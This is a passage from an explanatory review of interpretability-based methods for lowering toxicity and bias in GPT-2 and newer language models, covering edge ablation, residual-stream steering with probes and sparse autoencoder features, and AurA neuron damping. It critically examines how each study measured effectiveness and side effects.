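The paper reports no human ratings, so Detoxify scores are its only evidence of lower toxicity. It also reports only one run of each method. Another run with different random choices might select different edges, so a difference such as 0.328 against 0.351 could be normal variation between runs. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts or the uncertainty of the averages.

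The test passages may also have been too short. The original model's loss on OpenWebText was 4.264 nats, which is surprisingly high given that OpenAI's published perplexity for GPT-2 Small on WikiText-2 corresponds to about 3.4 nats. Short samples could explain the high loss because they give the model little context. If the samples were short, the test could have missed damage that appears only in longer passages.

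There is also no comparison with cutting other edges. If 12 randomly chosen cuts lowered toxicity just as much, the learned mask would be no better than chance at choosing edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, includes this kind of control. Cutting the 20 highest-ranked edges nearly eliminated the behaviour in every model tested, while cutting other sets of 20 edges had no comparable effect. The study also removed the circuit and searched the rest of the network for a backup, but found no strong one. Both checks would be easy to apply to toxicity in GPT-2 Small. The second is particularly relevant because the model still produced plenty of toxic text after the cuts, possibly through other routes.

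### Later work on cutting edges

No later study appears to have repeated the toxicity experiment, on GPT-2 or on a larger model. The closest follow-up is about social bias. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for edges in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 that affect how the models complete sentences about nationalities and professions. They estimated each edge's effect from its gradient, using essentially the formula for ∂L/∂w above, instead of training a mask. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together.

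They then disrupted the most important edges by replacing their signals with those from an altered prompt. For instance, they changed "Afghan people are so" to "Emirati people are so" because the models had shown no bias about Emiratis. They did this for 400 edges in GPT-2 Small and also tested that model on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on recognising names.

| Prompts used to find the edges | Change in bias | Grammar test | Name test |
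|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |

The reductions in bias are similar in size to Li and colleagues' reductions in toxicity, but the side effects are much larger for the nationality prompts. This may be partly because Chandna and colleagues chose edges only by their effect on bias, whereas the mask's objective also penalises damage to ordinary text. They also disrupted far more edges than the 12 in Li and colleagues' smaller edit. Their results show that edges involved in an unwanted behaviour can also support ordinary language skills. A test of average loss might not reveal this, and Li and colleagues ran no tests of specific skills.

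The important edges were also unstable. The two nationality prompts in the table differ only in the words "As expected", yet their most important edges hardly overlapped. Fine-tuning a model on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences, also changed which edges were most important. In GPT-2 Large, the same edge-cutting procedure reduced bias by 71% for one nationality prompt and increased it by 9% for the other.

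Li and colleagues learned their mask from 4chan posts and tested it on other 4chan posts, so the 12 edges it cuts may matter much less when GPT-2 produces an insult after a harmless opening. Testing the ablated model on the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would be a straightforward way to find out.

Chandna and colleagues' way of replacing signals would be hard to use for toxicity because it needs a neutral counterpart of the same length for each prompt. Finding one is simple when a single word determines the nationality, but an abusive post has no obvious counterpart. Zero and mean ablation avoid this problem because the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt.

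Another approach uses the graph only to decide what to retrain. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched GPT-2 Small with 5,083 sentences of the form "The nurse said that", which tend to prompt a stereotypical pronoun. They used three search methods, including a learned mask over attention heads and a program that tests edges one at a time. Five heads appeared in all three selections. Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned the selected heads, which reduced gender bias with less damage to general language ability than fine-tuning the whole model.

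Chintam and colleagues preferred fine-tuning partly because changing signals requires an intervention every time the model runs. Cutting an edge has the same drawback, because the software has to calculate a separate input for each affected component. The heads they found were mostly in the later layers, whereas an earlier study using different test sentences found them in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the choice of examples influences which components a search selects.

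Researchers have also applied learned edge masks to unlearning, which means making a model forget particular material. *CLUE* (2025) learns one circuit for the responses the model should stop giving and another for those it should keep. It then determines whether a component's inputs act like an AND gate or an OR gate. If the component needs both of two signals (AND), cutting one edge stops it, but if either signal suffices (OR), both edges have to be cut. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses edge scores to predict which examples will be hard to make a model forget.

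Recent work on toxicity has mostly targeted larger units than edges. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects attention heads estimated to be both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, then steers or fine-tunes them. It reports up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than the methods it was compared with. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) edits whole groups of layers in newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Editing MLP layers lowered the share of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama 3.2, but editing attention layers alone raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh conclude that toxicity is "not isolated to a single pathway". If the same is true of GPT-2 Small, it would help explain why toxicity remained at 0.328 after 12 cuts and 0.280 after 84.

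## Subtracting a toxic direction during generation

Steering leaves GPT-2's weights and connections alone. While the model generates text, the experimenter subtracts the same vector from the residual stream at every token:

x ← x − αW

W is a direction associated with toxic text, and α sets how far to move the residual stream away from it. Finding a good W is the hard part. Researchers have taken it from the value vectors of GPT-2's neurons, a linear probe trained to recognise toxic comments, and the features of a sparse autoencoder.

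### How the subtraction changes the next word

The effect is easiest to work out at the end of the network, where Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues intervened. GPT-2 scores each vocabulary token by the dot product of its vector t with the stream. Subtracting αW therefore lowers the token's score by α(t · W) and multiplies its probability, before normalisation, by

exp(−α(t · W))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swear word has a score of 6.0 and "it" has one of 5.5. The swear word is then e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as probable as "it". If t · W is 0.05 for the swear word and −0.01 for "it", subtracting 30W changes their scores to 4.5 and 5.8, which makes "it" about 3.7 times as probable as the swear word.

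Since t · W doesn't depend on the prompt, subtraction at the very end works much like a fixed penalty on each word, proportional to how well the word matches W. A word gets the same penalty in a harmless sentence as in an abusive one. The penalty is only approximately fixed, because GPT-2 rescales the stream before it scores the tokens. Geva and colleagues tested how much this rescaling matters when reading a value vector as a list of promoted words. The top 30 tokens with and without rescaling overlapped by 64.5% on average, whereas the lists for random vectors and real ones hardly overlapped.

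The effect of subtracting the direction in an earlier layer is harder to predict, because every later layer takes the altered stream as input. Values of α also can't be compared directly across models. Yang and colleagues used 30 for GPT-2 Medium and 2 for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta.

### Adding harmless directions

In 2022, Geva and colleagues added directions that promote harmless words instead of subtracting toxic ones. They based this on a study of how MLP layers determine the next token. For the 10 most influential neurons in each layer, they calculated the score, m(t · v), that each neuron added to a candidate token. When a layer moved the token that the model finally predicted into first place, that token's 10 scores had a mean of 1.3, and the highest averaged 8.5. When a layer moved a token out of first place, that token's mean score was 0.1. Tokens therefore seemed to lose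 first place because neurons raised other tokens' scores more, and seldom because neurons lowered their own scores. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

If the network works mainly by promoting words, promoting harmless ones should displace toxic ones. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes searching the lists of the 30 words that each of GPT-2's value vectors promotes most, looking for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked 10 vectors. One promoted "thank" and "apologies", another "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and a third "should", "ought" and "wisely". The vectors came from layers 14 to 23, so the model must have been larger than GPT-2 Small, and its starting perplexity matches GPT-2 Medium's.

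They then held each chosen neuron's activity at 3, a high value for this model, at every token. Compared with the unedited model, this adds (3 − mᵢ)vᵢ to the stream for each neuron i.

For comparison, they also picked vectors automatically. They joined each vector's top 30 tokens into one text, scored it with Perspective, and drew 10 vectors at random from those with scores below 0.1. The baselines were two existing methods, self-debiasing and a word filter. Self-debiasing adds text that prompts the model to produce toxic output, finds which words become more probable, and lowers their probability in the real continuation. The word filter bans a list of words. The table gives the share of continuations on the challenge subset that Perspective scored above 0.5.

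| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 | – |
| 10 vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 | 0.15 |
| 10 random vectors with non-toxic words | 52.7% | 23.8 | 0.09 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 | 0.10 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the random-vector control, forcing 10 arbitrary harmless neurons to a high value noticeably damaged the model but reduced the share of toxic continuations by only a tenth, compared with almost half for the hand-picked vectors. The choice of words therefore seems to matter, although the comparison uses only one set of 10 vectors of each kind, and the hand-picked set also disturbed the model more.

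It is less clear that the hand-picked vectors work better than self-debiasing. They removed more toxicity, but they increased loss 1.5 times as much, and Geva and colleagues report results at only one strength for each method. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the continuations focused more on thanks, safety and good conduct. Geva and colleagues warn that their method makes toxic text less likely but doesn't eliminate it, and they advise against using it in practice without further work.

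### Finding toxic directions with a probe

Lee and colleagues looked for directions that promote toxic words and subtracted them from the stream of GPT-2 Medium. They began with a linear probe trained on 90% of Jigsaw's 561,808 labelled comments. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's stream over all tokens to get a single vector x̄, and trained W to predict the label:

P(toxic | x̄) = softmax(W x̄)

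The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, but that is less impressive if most of the comments are harmless. With nine harmless comments for every toxic one, a classifier that labeled everything harmless would be right 90% of the time.

A probe that recognises toxicity may not give a good direction for steering. It might rely on something that accompanies abuse in comments, such as repeated punctuation, but has little to do with the words the model generates. However, the vocabulary tokens that best matched W were nearly all strong profanities, so subtracting W near the output should make those words less probable.

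Lee and colleagues next ranked the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors by cosine similarity to the probe vector W and kept the top 128. The closest match, neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others are more specialised. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and another in layer 19 promotes sexual terms.

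To summarise the 128 vectors, they applied singular value decomposition. The first singular vector is the direction u, of length 1, that maximises

Σ (vᵢ · u)²

The first singular vector is the single direction that accounts for as much as possible of all 128 value vectors. Each later singular vector does the same among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues found that the first vector matched profanity and insults, while the second and third matched sexual vocabulary. They got similar results with other numbers of value vectors.

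### Results in GPT-2 Medium

They then subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued the 1,199 challenge prompts. The toxicity scores are average Perspective scores.

| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Change in toxicity | Perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | – | 21.7 | – |
| Probe | 0.245 | −46% | 23.56 | 0.08 |
| Value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | −33% | 23.30 | 0.07 |
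| First singular vector | 0.268 | −41% | 23.48 | 0.08 |
| None, but trained with DPO | 0.208 | −54% | 23.34 | 0.07 |

With perplexity matched to the DPO model's, the two directions that combine many signals reduced toxicity more than a single neuron's vector. DPO reduced it more than all three. The remaining differences in perplexity are too small to explain much of the differences in toxicity.

The study did not test whether subtracting an unrelated vector that damages the model as much would also reduce toxicity. Geva and colleagues' random vectors partly provide this control, since they raised the loss by a similar amount but barely reduced toxicity.

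For the prompt "Holy", the original model's five most probable next tokens were a swear word, "crap", "cow", "hell" and another swear word. After Lee and colleagues subtracted the value vector of neuron 770, the top five were "Cow", "Grail", "cow", an exclamation mark and "Cross". The model then continued the prompt with "Cow! I've been waiting for this for a while."

A second prompt, "You are such a piece of", suggests a side effect. "Trash" and "garbage" were in the top five before the subtraction but not after it. That is welcome in an insult, but because both words are on this neuron's list, a fixed penalty would also make them less probable in a sentence about household waste. This would hardly change perplexity on Wikipedia, where such words are rare.

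Lee and colleagues ran these experiments to check that the vectors help produce toxic text. The results are better evidence that subtraction reduces toxicity than that GPT-2 relies on these neurons. Close to the output, subtracting any vector that matches swear words makes those words less probable, even if its neuron is rarely active. Silencing the neuron would be a more direct test of whether GPT-2 relies on it.

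### One direction or several

Profanity, insults and sexual terms may not share one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated the decomposition on GPT-2 Medium, the first singular vector matched strong profanity, the second milder words such as "stupid" and "darn", and the third sexual terms. Of the model's value vectors, 74.7% pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. This made it hard to sort neurons into toxic and non-toxic groups, so Yang and colleagues kept to a single probe.

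However, chance alone would produce a figure of about 75%. If a value vector is unrelated to toxicity, each comparison is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that the three signs don't all agree is 1 − 2 × (1/2)³, or 75%. Most of GPT-2's value vectors presumably have little to do with toxicity. The 74.7% is therefore weak evidence that toxic neurons conflict with each other, though the different word lists still suggest that a single direction doesn't fully capture toxicity.

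### More subtraction, more damage

Yang and colleagues also trained their own probe (95.6% accurate) on GPT-2 Medium and subtracted its direction at two strengths. They did the same with three newer models, scoring the text with Detoxify and measuring loss on WikiText-2.

| Model | α | Toxicity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.545 | 3.08 |
| | 30 | 0.310 | 3.19 |
| | 40 | 0.250 | 3.34 |
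| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.94 |
| | 2 | 0.335 | 2.72 |
| | 3 | 0.267 | 3.53 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0 | 0.488 | 4.61 |
| | 3 | 0.260 | 5.52 |
| | 5 | 0.251 | 5.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.507 | 1.76 |
| | 5 | 0.350 | 2.23 |
| | 7 | 0.319 | 2.63 |

The GPT-2 result at α = 30 agrees well with Lee and colleagues' result. Toxicity fell by 43% in one study and 46% in the other, with about 0.1 nats of added loss in each, even though the studies used different classifiers. The studies aren't fully independent, because Lee is an author of both.

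Raising α from 30 to 40 gave a much worse trade-off. The first 30 units lowered GPT-2's toxicity score by 0.235 and added 0.11 nats of loss. The next 10 lowered it by only 0.060 and added 0.15 nats. Per unit of α, toxicity fell almost as fast as before, but loss rose four times as fast. Word overlap with Wikipedia, which had fallen only from 0.193 to 0.191 at α = 30, dropped to 0.180 at α = 40.

A rough calculation suggests why. Treat the subtraction as a fixed penalty and write b for a token's match with the direction, t · W. If the model's probabilities are right on average, the expected rise in loss for a small α is about

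(α²/2) × Var(b)

where Var(b) is the variance of b across the model's predictions for the next token. Damage should therefore grow with the square of α. By this formula, going from 30 to 40 would multiply it by 1.8. The measured damage grew by a factor of 2.4 (from 0.11 to 0.26 nats), so at these strengths the formula is too optimistic. It also indicates where the damage occurs. If all plausible next words match W equally well, the variance is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. The cost arises where some plausible words match W and others don't.

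At the strengths that Yang and colleagues selected as best preserving language quality, probe steering raised perplexity by 12% in GPT-2 Medium and 60% in Mistral-7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Toxicity fell by 43% in GPT-2 Medium, 31% in Mistral-7B, 32% in Llama 3.1 and 47% in Gemma 2, so the larger increases in perplexity came with little or no extra reduction in toxicity. Results from GPT-2 alone would greatly understate how much probe steering damages language quality in the other three models.

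### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe compresses everything that distinguishes toxic comments into one direction, and training it requires labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands of narrower directions, and its training needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild the stream vector x from a few active features:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

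Each number in h is the activity of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training keeps most activities at zero. A feature resembles a neuron in GPT-2's MLP because a row of W_enc acts as its key and a column of W_dec acts as its value vector. But the features are part of the SAE, and GPT-2 doesn't use them. Features are appealing because a person can look up which texts activate one before deciding to steer with it.

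Goyal and colleagues tried this approach on GPT-2 Small, using publicly available SAEs with about 25,000 features for each 768-number stream vector. They tested it at layer 5, near the middle of the network, and layer 10, near the end.

To find toxic features, the researchers wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and ran it through the SAE. They collected the five features that activated most strongly and, separately, the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then read each feature's automatically written explanation on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and discarded features that seemed irrelevant. This left three to eight per layer for each selection method. Features chosen by frequency gave better results overall. The procedure favours features for overt abuse, because these terms won't activate a feature for politely worded contempt.

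### Ablation and three kinds of steering

Goyal and colleagues' mildest intervention, feature ablation, sets a toxic feature's activity to zero. This removes the feature's contribution at that token and has no effect where the feature was already inactive.

Steering instead subtracts the feature's decoder column, v, in an amount that doesn't depend on how active the feature is at that moment:

x ← x − s · a_max · v

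Here a_max is the feature's highest activity on the SAE's training data, and s is the steering strength, from 0.5 to 2.5. They tried using the feature's average activity instead of a_max, but it was close to zero because the features they examined were active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. Scaling by a_max makes steering very forceful. At s = 1, steering subtracts as much as the feature ever contributed on the training data, even from tokens where the feature is inactive.

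They compared three rules for when to subtract:

- Constant steering changes every token in every text.
- Per-input steering changes every token, but only in texts where at least one token activates a toxic feature above a threshold.
- Per-token steering changes only the tokens that activate a toxic feature.

In a ten-word sentence where one word activates a toxic feature, constant and per-input steering would change the stream at all ten words, while per-token steering would change it only at that word. In a sentence with no such word, only constant steering would change anything. Varying the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 made no significant difference, probably because the features are almost always either clearly active or at zero.

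On the challenge prompts, ablation lowered GPT-2 Small's average toxicity score by about 0.14 at either layer, or by 0.11 with features chosen by strength of activity, but DPO lowered it more. Constant steering with one layer-5 feature brought the score close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, below DPO and every other baseline. A layer-10 feature was somewhat less effective. With features chosen by strength of activity, however, layer 10 did better than layer 5, so the difference may depend more on which feature the search finds than on the layer's depth. Goyal and colleagues tried the candidate features one at a time and reported the best, so the results for constant steering are slightly optimistic.

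Per-token steering was weaker than per-input steering in GPT-2 Small, by 0.05 to 0.12. This may be partly because of timing. If a feature is active mainly on the toxic word itself, per-token steering starts only after that word is in the text, so it can influence later words but can't prevent the toxic one.

### Low toxicity, incoherent text

The near-zero scores all came at strengths above 1.5, where almost everything GPT-2 Small wrote under constant steering was incoherent, so they don't count as a success. At a strength of 0.5, fluency was about the same as without steering. Ablation also did little harm to fluency.

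The contrast between ablation and strong steering fits Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and inserting misleading information. Ablation mostly deletes information, whereas strong steering pushes the residual stream far in a direction it would rarely or never take otherwise, and later layers then process the altered stream.

Per-input steering may be the best of these options for GPT-2 Small. At higher strengths, it reduced toxicity more than the baselines did and kept more of the text at least partly fluent than constant steering did. But the fluency comparison includes prompts with no active toxic feature, where per-input steering does nothing and the text stays as fluent as before. When a toxic feature is active, per-input steering changes every token, as constant steering does. Rating the fluency of only the steered continuations would show whether they are more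 fluent than those from constant steering.

Results for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 were very different. Constant steering at a strength of 2.5 lowered its toxicity score to 0.11, compared with the 0.488 that Yang and colleagues measured for the unsteered model with the same prompts and classifier. Fluency ratings stayed close to the unsteered model's. The main exception was per-input steering at layer 20 and the highest strength, which produced noticeably more incoherent text. Ablation lowered the toxicity score by only 0.05 to 0.08, a smaller effect than in GPT-2 Small.

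Goyal and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Gemma 2 is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Small and may tolerate disturbances better, or the difference may come from its SAEs, which use another activation function. A third possibility is that a strength of 2.5 changes the stream much less in Gemma 2 than in GPT-2 Small, because strength is set relative to the feature's highest activity, not to the length of the stream vector. Measuring the subtracted vector's length as a share of the stream vector's length in both models would test this.

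The fluency ratings may also understate the damage to Gemma 2. When Yang and colleagues steered the same model with a probe, its loss on WikiText-2 rose by 0.91 nats. Goyal and colleagues used other directions and layers, so their steering may have done less damage, but they report no perplexity to confirm this.

As a check on the scoring, Perspective was also run on the text from one experiment, an ablation in Gemma 2, and its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Detoxify's. The text in that experiment remained fluent, so the result doesn't show how either classifier handles the incoherent text from GPT-2 Small.

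### What stable benchmark scores can show

GPT-2 Small's scores on the seven benchmarks barely changed even as its writing collapsed. Even at a strength of 2.5, the largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. This is less surprising given that the model doesn't have to write an answer in these tests. The software calculates the probability that the model gives each listed answer and counts the highest as the model's choice. If steering made "yes" and "no" each a thousand times less probable, the score would stay the same, but the model would almost never write either word.

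A stable score therefore shows, at most, that steering mostly preserved the model's ranking of the listed answers. It shows little if the model was already close to guessing before steering, as GPT-2 Small probably was on some of the tests. Suppose a model scores 28% on a test of 1,000 four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Losing all of its ability would lower its score by 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise when the standard error is 1.4 points. Benchmark results should include the score expected from guessing, so that readers can see how much ability the steering could have destroyed.

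Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering leaves the model's knowledge intact. Their evidence is stronger for Gemma 2 than for GPT-2 Small, because Gemma 2 is a more capable model, its largest drop was about 2%, and the quality of its writing also held up.

### Narrow features and broad behaviour

Goyal and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 with the best feature from a larger SAE left toxicity scores 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best feature from a smaller one (about 65,000 versus 16,000 features), although a larger SAE might be expected to give cleaner directions and so steer better.

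They attribute this to feature splitting, in which one general feature tends to break up into several specific ones as an SAE grows. In an example they cite, a feature for words beginning with L split into one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. A general feature for abusive language might likewise split into separate features for different kinds of insult, and subtracting one would leave the others in place.

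To counter this, they subtracted the sum of all the toxic features they had found in the larger SAE. The gap shrank from 0.062 to 0.01, with no loss of fluency. Some of the improvement may come from subtracting a longer vector. They scaled the sum by the average of the features' usual amounts, and a sum of four equally long vectors at right angles to each other is twice as long as any one of them. Still, Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium when they held the damage roughly equal. The probe and the first singular vector both did better than a single neuron's vector. Narrow directions are easier to inspect, but toxic language is broad enough that subtracting only one tends to leave much of it.

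## Turning down neurons that respond to toxic text

Suau and colleagues turned down many neurons at once instead of subtracting one vector from the residual stream. Their method, AurA (AUROC adaptation), scores each neuron by how well its activity separates toxic sentences from harmless ones, then weakens the best detectors the most. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the toxicity probability by about a quarter and slightly improved the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Toxicity fell much more in several newer models.

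### Scoring each neuron as a detector

Suau and colleagues took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's labelled comments. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded every neuron's highest response to any token, measured before the activation function σ. A neuron's AUROC is the share of the million pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic sentence in which its recorded response to the toxic sentence is higher.

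Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 3.1 and 0.8 for two toxic sentences, and 1.2 and 0.4 for two harmless ones. The toxic sentence has the higher number in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The search covers the outputs of both weight matrices in each MLP but excludes attention. Across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, that makes 48 × (6,400 + 1,600) = 384,000 units. The second matrix's 1,600 outputs per layer are the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, which are not neurons in the usual sense.

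Taking the highest response favors longer sentences, because they have more chances to produce a high value. If the toxic sentences were longer on average, even an unrelated neuron would score above the chance level of 0.5. In a later paper from the same group at Apple, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues average over tokens instead and report that this is more robust for their own method.

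### Three ways to turn a neuron down

Suau and colleagues compared three interventions on a neuron's response z:

- Zeroing sets z to 0 for the k neurons with the highest AUROC.
- Constant damping multiplies z by the same number α, between 0 and 1, for the top k neurons.
- AurA multiplies z by 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) for every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5.

AurA multiplies a neuron's output by 0.5 if its AUROC is 0.75, by 0.2 if its AUROC is 0.9, and by 0 if it detects toxic text perfectly. Zeroing requires a search for the best k, and constant damping requires a search for both k and α, whereas AurA has nothing to tune.

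Turning neurons down does not slow generation. A layer computes its responses as z = Wx + b, so multiplying a neuron's row of W and its entry in b by the factor has the same effect as multiplying its response each time. The experimenter makes this change once and saves the edited model, which is the same size as the original.

Because the factor acts before σ, it doesn't scale the neuron's final activity in exact proportion. In GPT-2, halving a response of 2 lowers the activity from 1.95 to 0.84, a drop of slightly more than half. Halving a response of −3 moves the activity from −0.004 to −0.10, so a neuron that was practically off becomes slightly active. The edit therefore also has small effects on text that doesn't activate the toxic neurons.

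### Why zeroing many neurons fails

The idea grew out of experiments on adding a concept to GPT-2's output. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) identified the neurons that best detected a concept and fixed each one at its typical value for text containing that concept. GPT-2 Large wrote about birds when they fixed 60 to 80 of its 414,720 neurons, and repeated the word "bird" when they fixed 200. They also reported, without giving numbers, that setting such neurons to zero did not remove a concept.

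The 2024 study measured this on MPT-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The toxicity column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Intervention | Neurons changed | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.333 | 5.98 |
| Zeroing | Best k | 0.290 | 6.04 |
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Over 1,000 |
| Constant damping | Best k | About 0.145 | 6.90 |
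| Constant damping | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Over 1,000 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 0.187 | 6.32 |

Zeroing a small number of neurons helped a little, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. Suau and colleagues suggest that zeroing so many neurons disrupts the model's computation, while damping preserves some of the signal about the current text. Damping with α at 0.5 gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity, even when they changed up to about 4,000 neurons.

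Changing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 probably affects a large part of the network, which may explain the collapse. An unrelated neuron is about as likely to land just above 0.5 as just below, and with 500 and 2,000 sentences, chance moves its AUROC by about 0.014. Zeroing sets such a neuron's response to 0, while AurA multiplies it by about 0.97. AurA can therefore include thousands of irrelevant neurons with little effect on the model.

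On MPT-7B, carefully tuned constant damping removed more toxicity than AurA but added 0.14 nats of loss, compared with 0.06 for AurA, so the choice between them depends on how much added loss is acceptable. AurA's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require a search for the damping strength.

### Results in GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B

AurA had its weakest effect on GPT-2 XL and its strongest on Mistral-7B. The toxicity figures use the same measure and come from the RoBERTa classifier.

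| Measure | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, AurA | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, all prompts | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.380 | 0.173 |
| Toxicity, toxic prompts | 0.751 | 0.679 | 0.738 | 0.486 |
| Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.282 | 0.183 | 0.283 | 0.088 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 29.07 | 28.11 | 6.24 | 6.96 |
| Perplexity, toxic comments | 195.6 | 260.0 | 167.6 | 299.1 |

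AurA reduced toxicity in GPT-2 XL by 35% on non-toxic prompts but by only 10% on toxic ones. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which changes less for the same improvement when toxicity is high. If all prompts within a group were alike, the chance that a single continuation is toxic would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.8% on non-toxic prompts (a 39% drop) and from 5.4% to 4.4% on toxic ones (an 18% drop). AurA therefore still seems to work less well on toxic prompts.

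The perplexities are more encouraging. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by 0.27 to 0.34 nats on the six categories of toxic comment and fell by 0.03 on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues' 12 cuts in GPT-2 Small raised the loss on toxic posts by only 0.07. Some of the rise in GPT-2 XL's loss could reflect the informal style of comments, so harmless comments would be a fairer comparison than Wikipedia. Choosing neurons that separate toxic comments from harmless ones should limit this problem but doesn't rule it out.

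It isn't clear why GPT-2 got better at predicting Wikipedia text. Its training text excluded Wikipedia, so turning down neurons that respond to abuse may have moved the model towards Wikipedia's more formal style. In that case, some of the drop in toxicity would be a by-product of the change in style.

### Why the effect is weaker in GPT-2 XL

Suau and colleagues don't test an explanation, but results in an appendix suggest a possible one. Of the models compared, GPT-2 XL had the fewest good detectors, and its best detector was weaker than the best in any other model. Suau and colleagues find the low number unsurprising in a smaller model. AurA bases the strength of its intervention on AUROC, so it automatically intervenes less in a model with weak detectors.

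The number of detectors doesn't fully explain how much toxicity fell. MPT-30B and Falcon-40B had the most detectors, yet their toxicity fell by only about 39%. Mistral-7B's toxicity fell by 54%, although it had fewer detectors than Falcon-7B or MPT-7B. Its best detector was the strongest of all.

Mistral-7B also has a different kind of MLP, called SwiGLU, in which a neuron's activity is the product of two separate responses. AurA can turn down both, and a factor of 0.5 on each would leave roughly a quarter of the product. Suau and colleagues point to this architecture to explain why zeroing worked better than AurA in Mistral-7B. Zeroing lowered toxicity to 0.103 with a perplexity of 6.78, beating AurA on both measures, so gentle damping isn't better than zeroing in every model.

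GPT-2 XL could probably have tolerated a stronger edit, since its perplexity on Wikipedia fell. Squaring every factor, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25, would be a simple way to test this. AurA is convenient because it has no strength setting, but this also means it has no built-in way to turn neurons down further in a model whose neurons are weak detectors of toxic text.

### Human ratings and question answering

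Human annotators compared continuations from the original and AurA-edited models on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. Five annotators, from a pool of 108, judged each pair. On average across seven models, they judged the edited model's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original model's less toxic in 14%, with the rest tied.

For GPT-2 XL the split was 28% to 23%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper marks this result as statistically significant, but the test was for whether the three possible answers were equally common, and they weren't, mainly because 49% were ties. For Mistral-7B the split was 37% to 12%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

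The test was also too small to detect the improvement in GPT-2 XL that the classifier measured. At the rough per-continuation rates above, about three of the 100 original continuations would be toxic, compared with between two and three of the edited ones. Variation between prompts would raise both numbers, but most pairs would still contain no clearly toxic text. The ratings therefore neither confirm nor contradict the automatic scores for this model.

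Annotators found GPT-2 XL's text about equally coherent with and without AurA (29% to 30%). For Mistral-7B, they found the original model's text more coherent in 39% of comparisons and AurA's in only 10%. Mistral-7B's average accuracy on the five question sets barely changed, from 57.3% to 57.2%, so it did not reflect the loss of quality that annotators noticed.

GPT-2 XL's average accuracy stayed at 38.9%, but its trivia score dropped from 6.0% to 4.9%, which means it answered nearly a fifth fewer trivia questions correctly. Small gains on social common sense and common misconceptions offset this drop in the average.

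### Detecting toxicity and causing it

Suau and colleagues conclude that they can identify the neurons "responsible for toxicity" by how well each one recognises toxic sentences. AurA's AUROC score alone doesn't establish this, because it measures only a neuron's response, which depends on its key vector, and not its effect, which depends on its value vector.

Two neurons could respond equally strongly to insults but have different effects, with one promoting further insults and the other promoting words such as "sorry" and "banned", which also follow insults on web forums. They would have the same AUROC, so AurA would turn both down by the same amount, but turning down the second could make the text more toxic.

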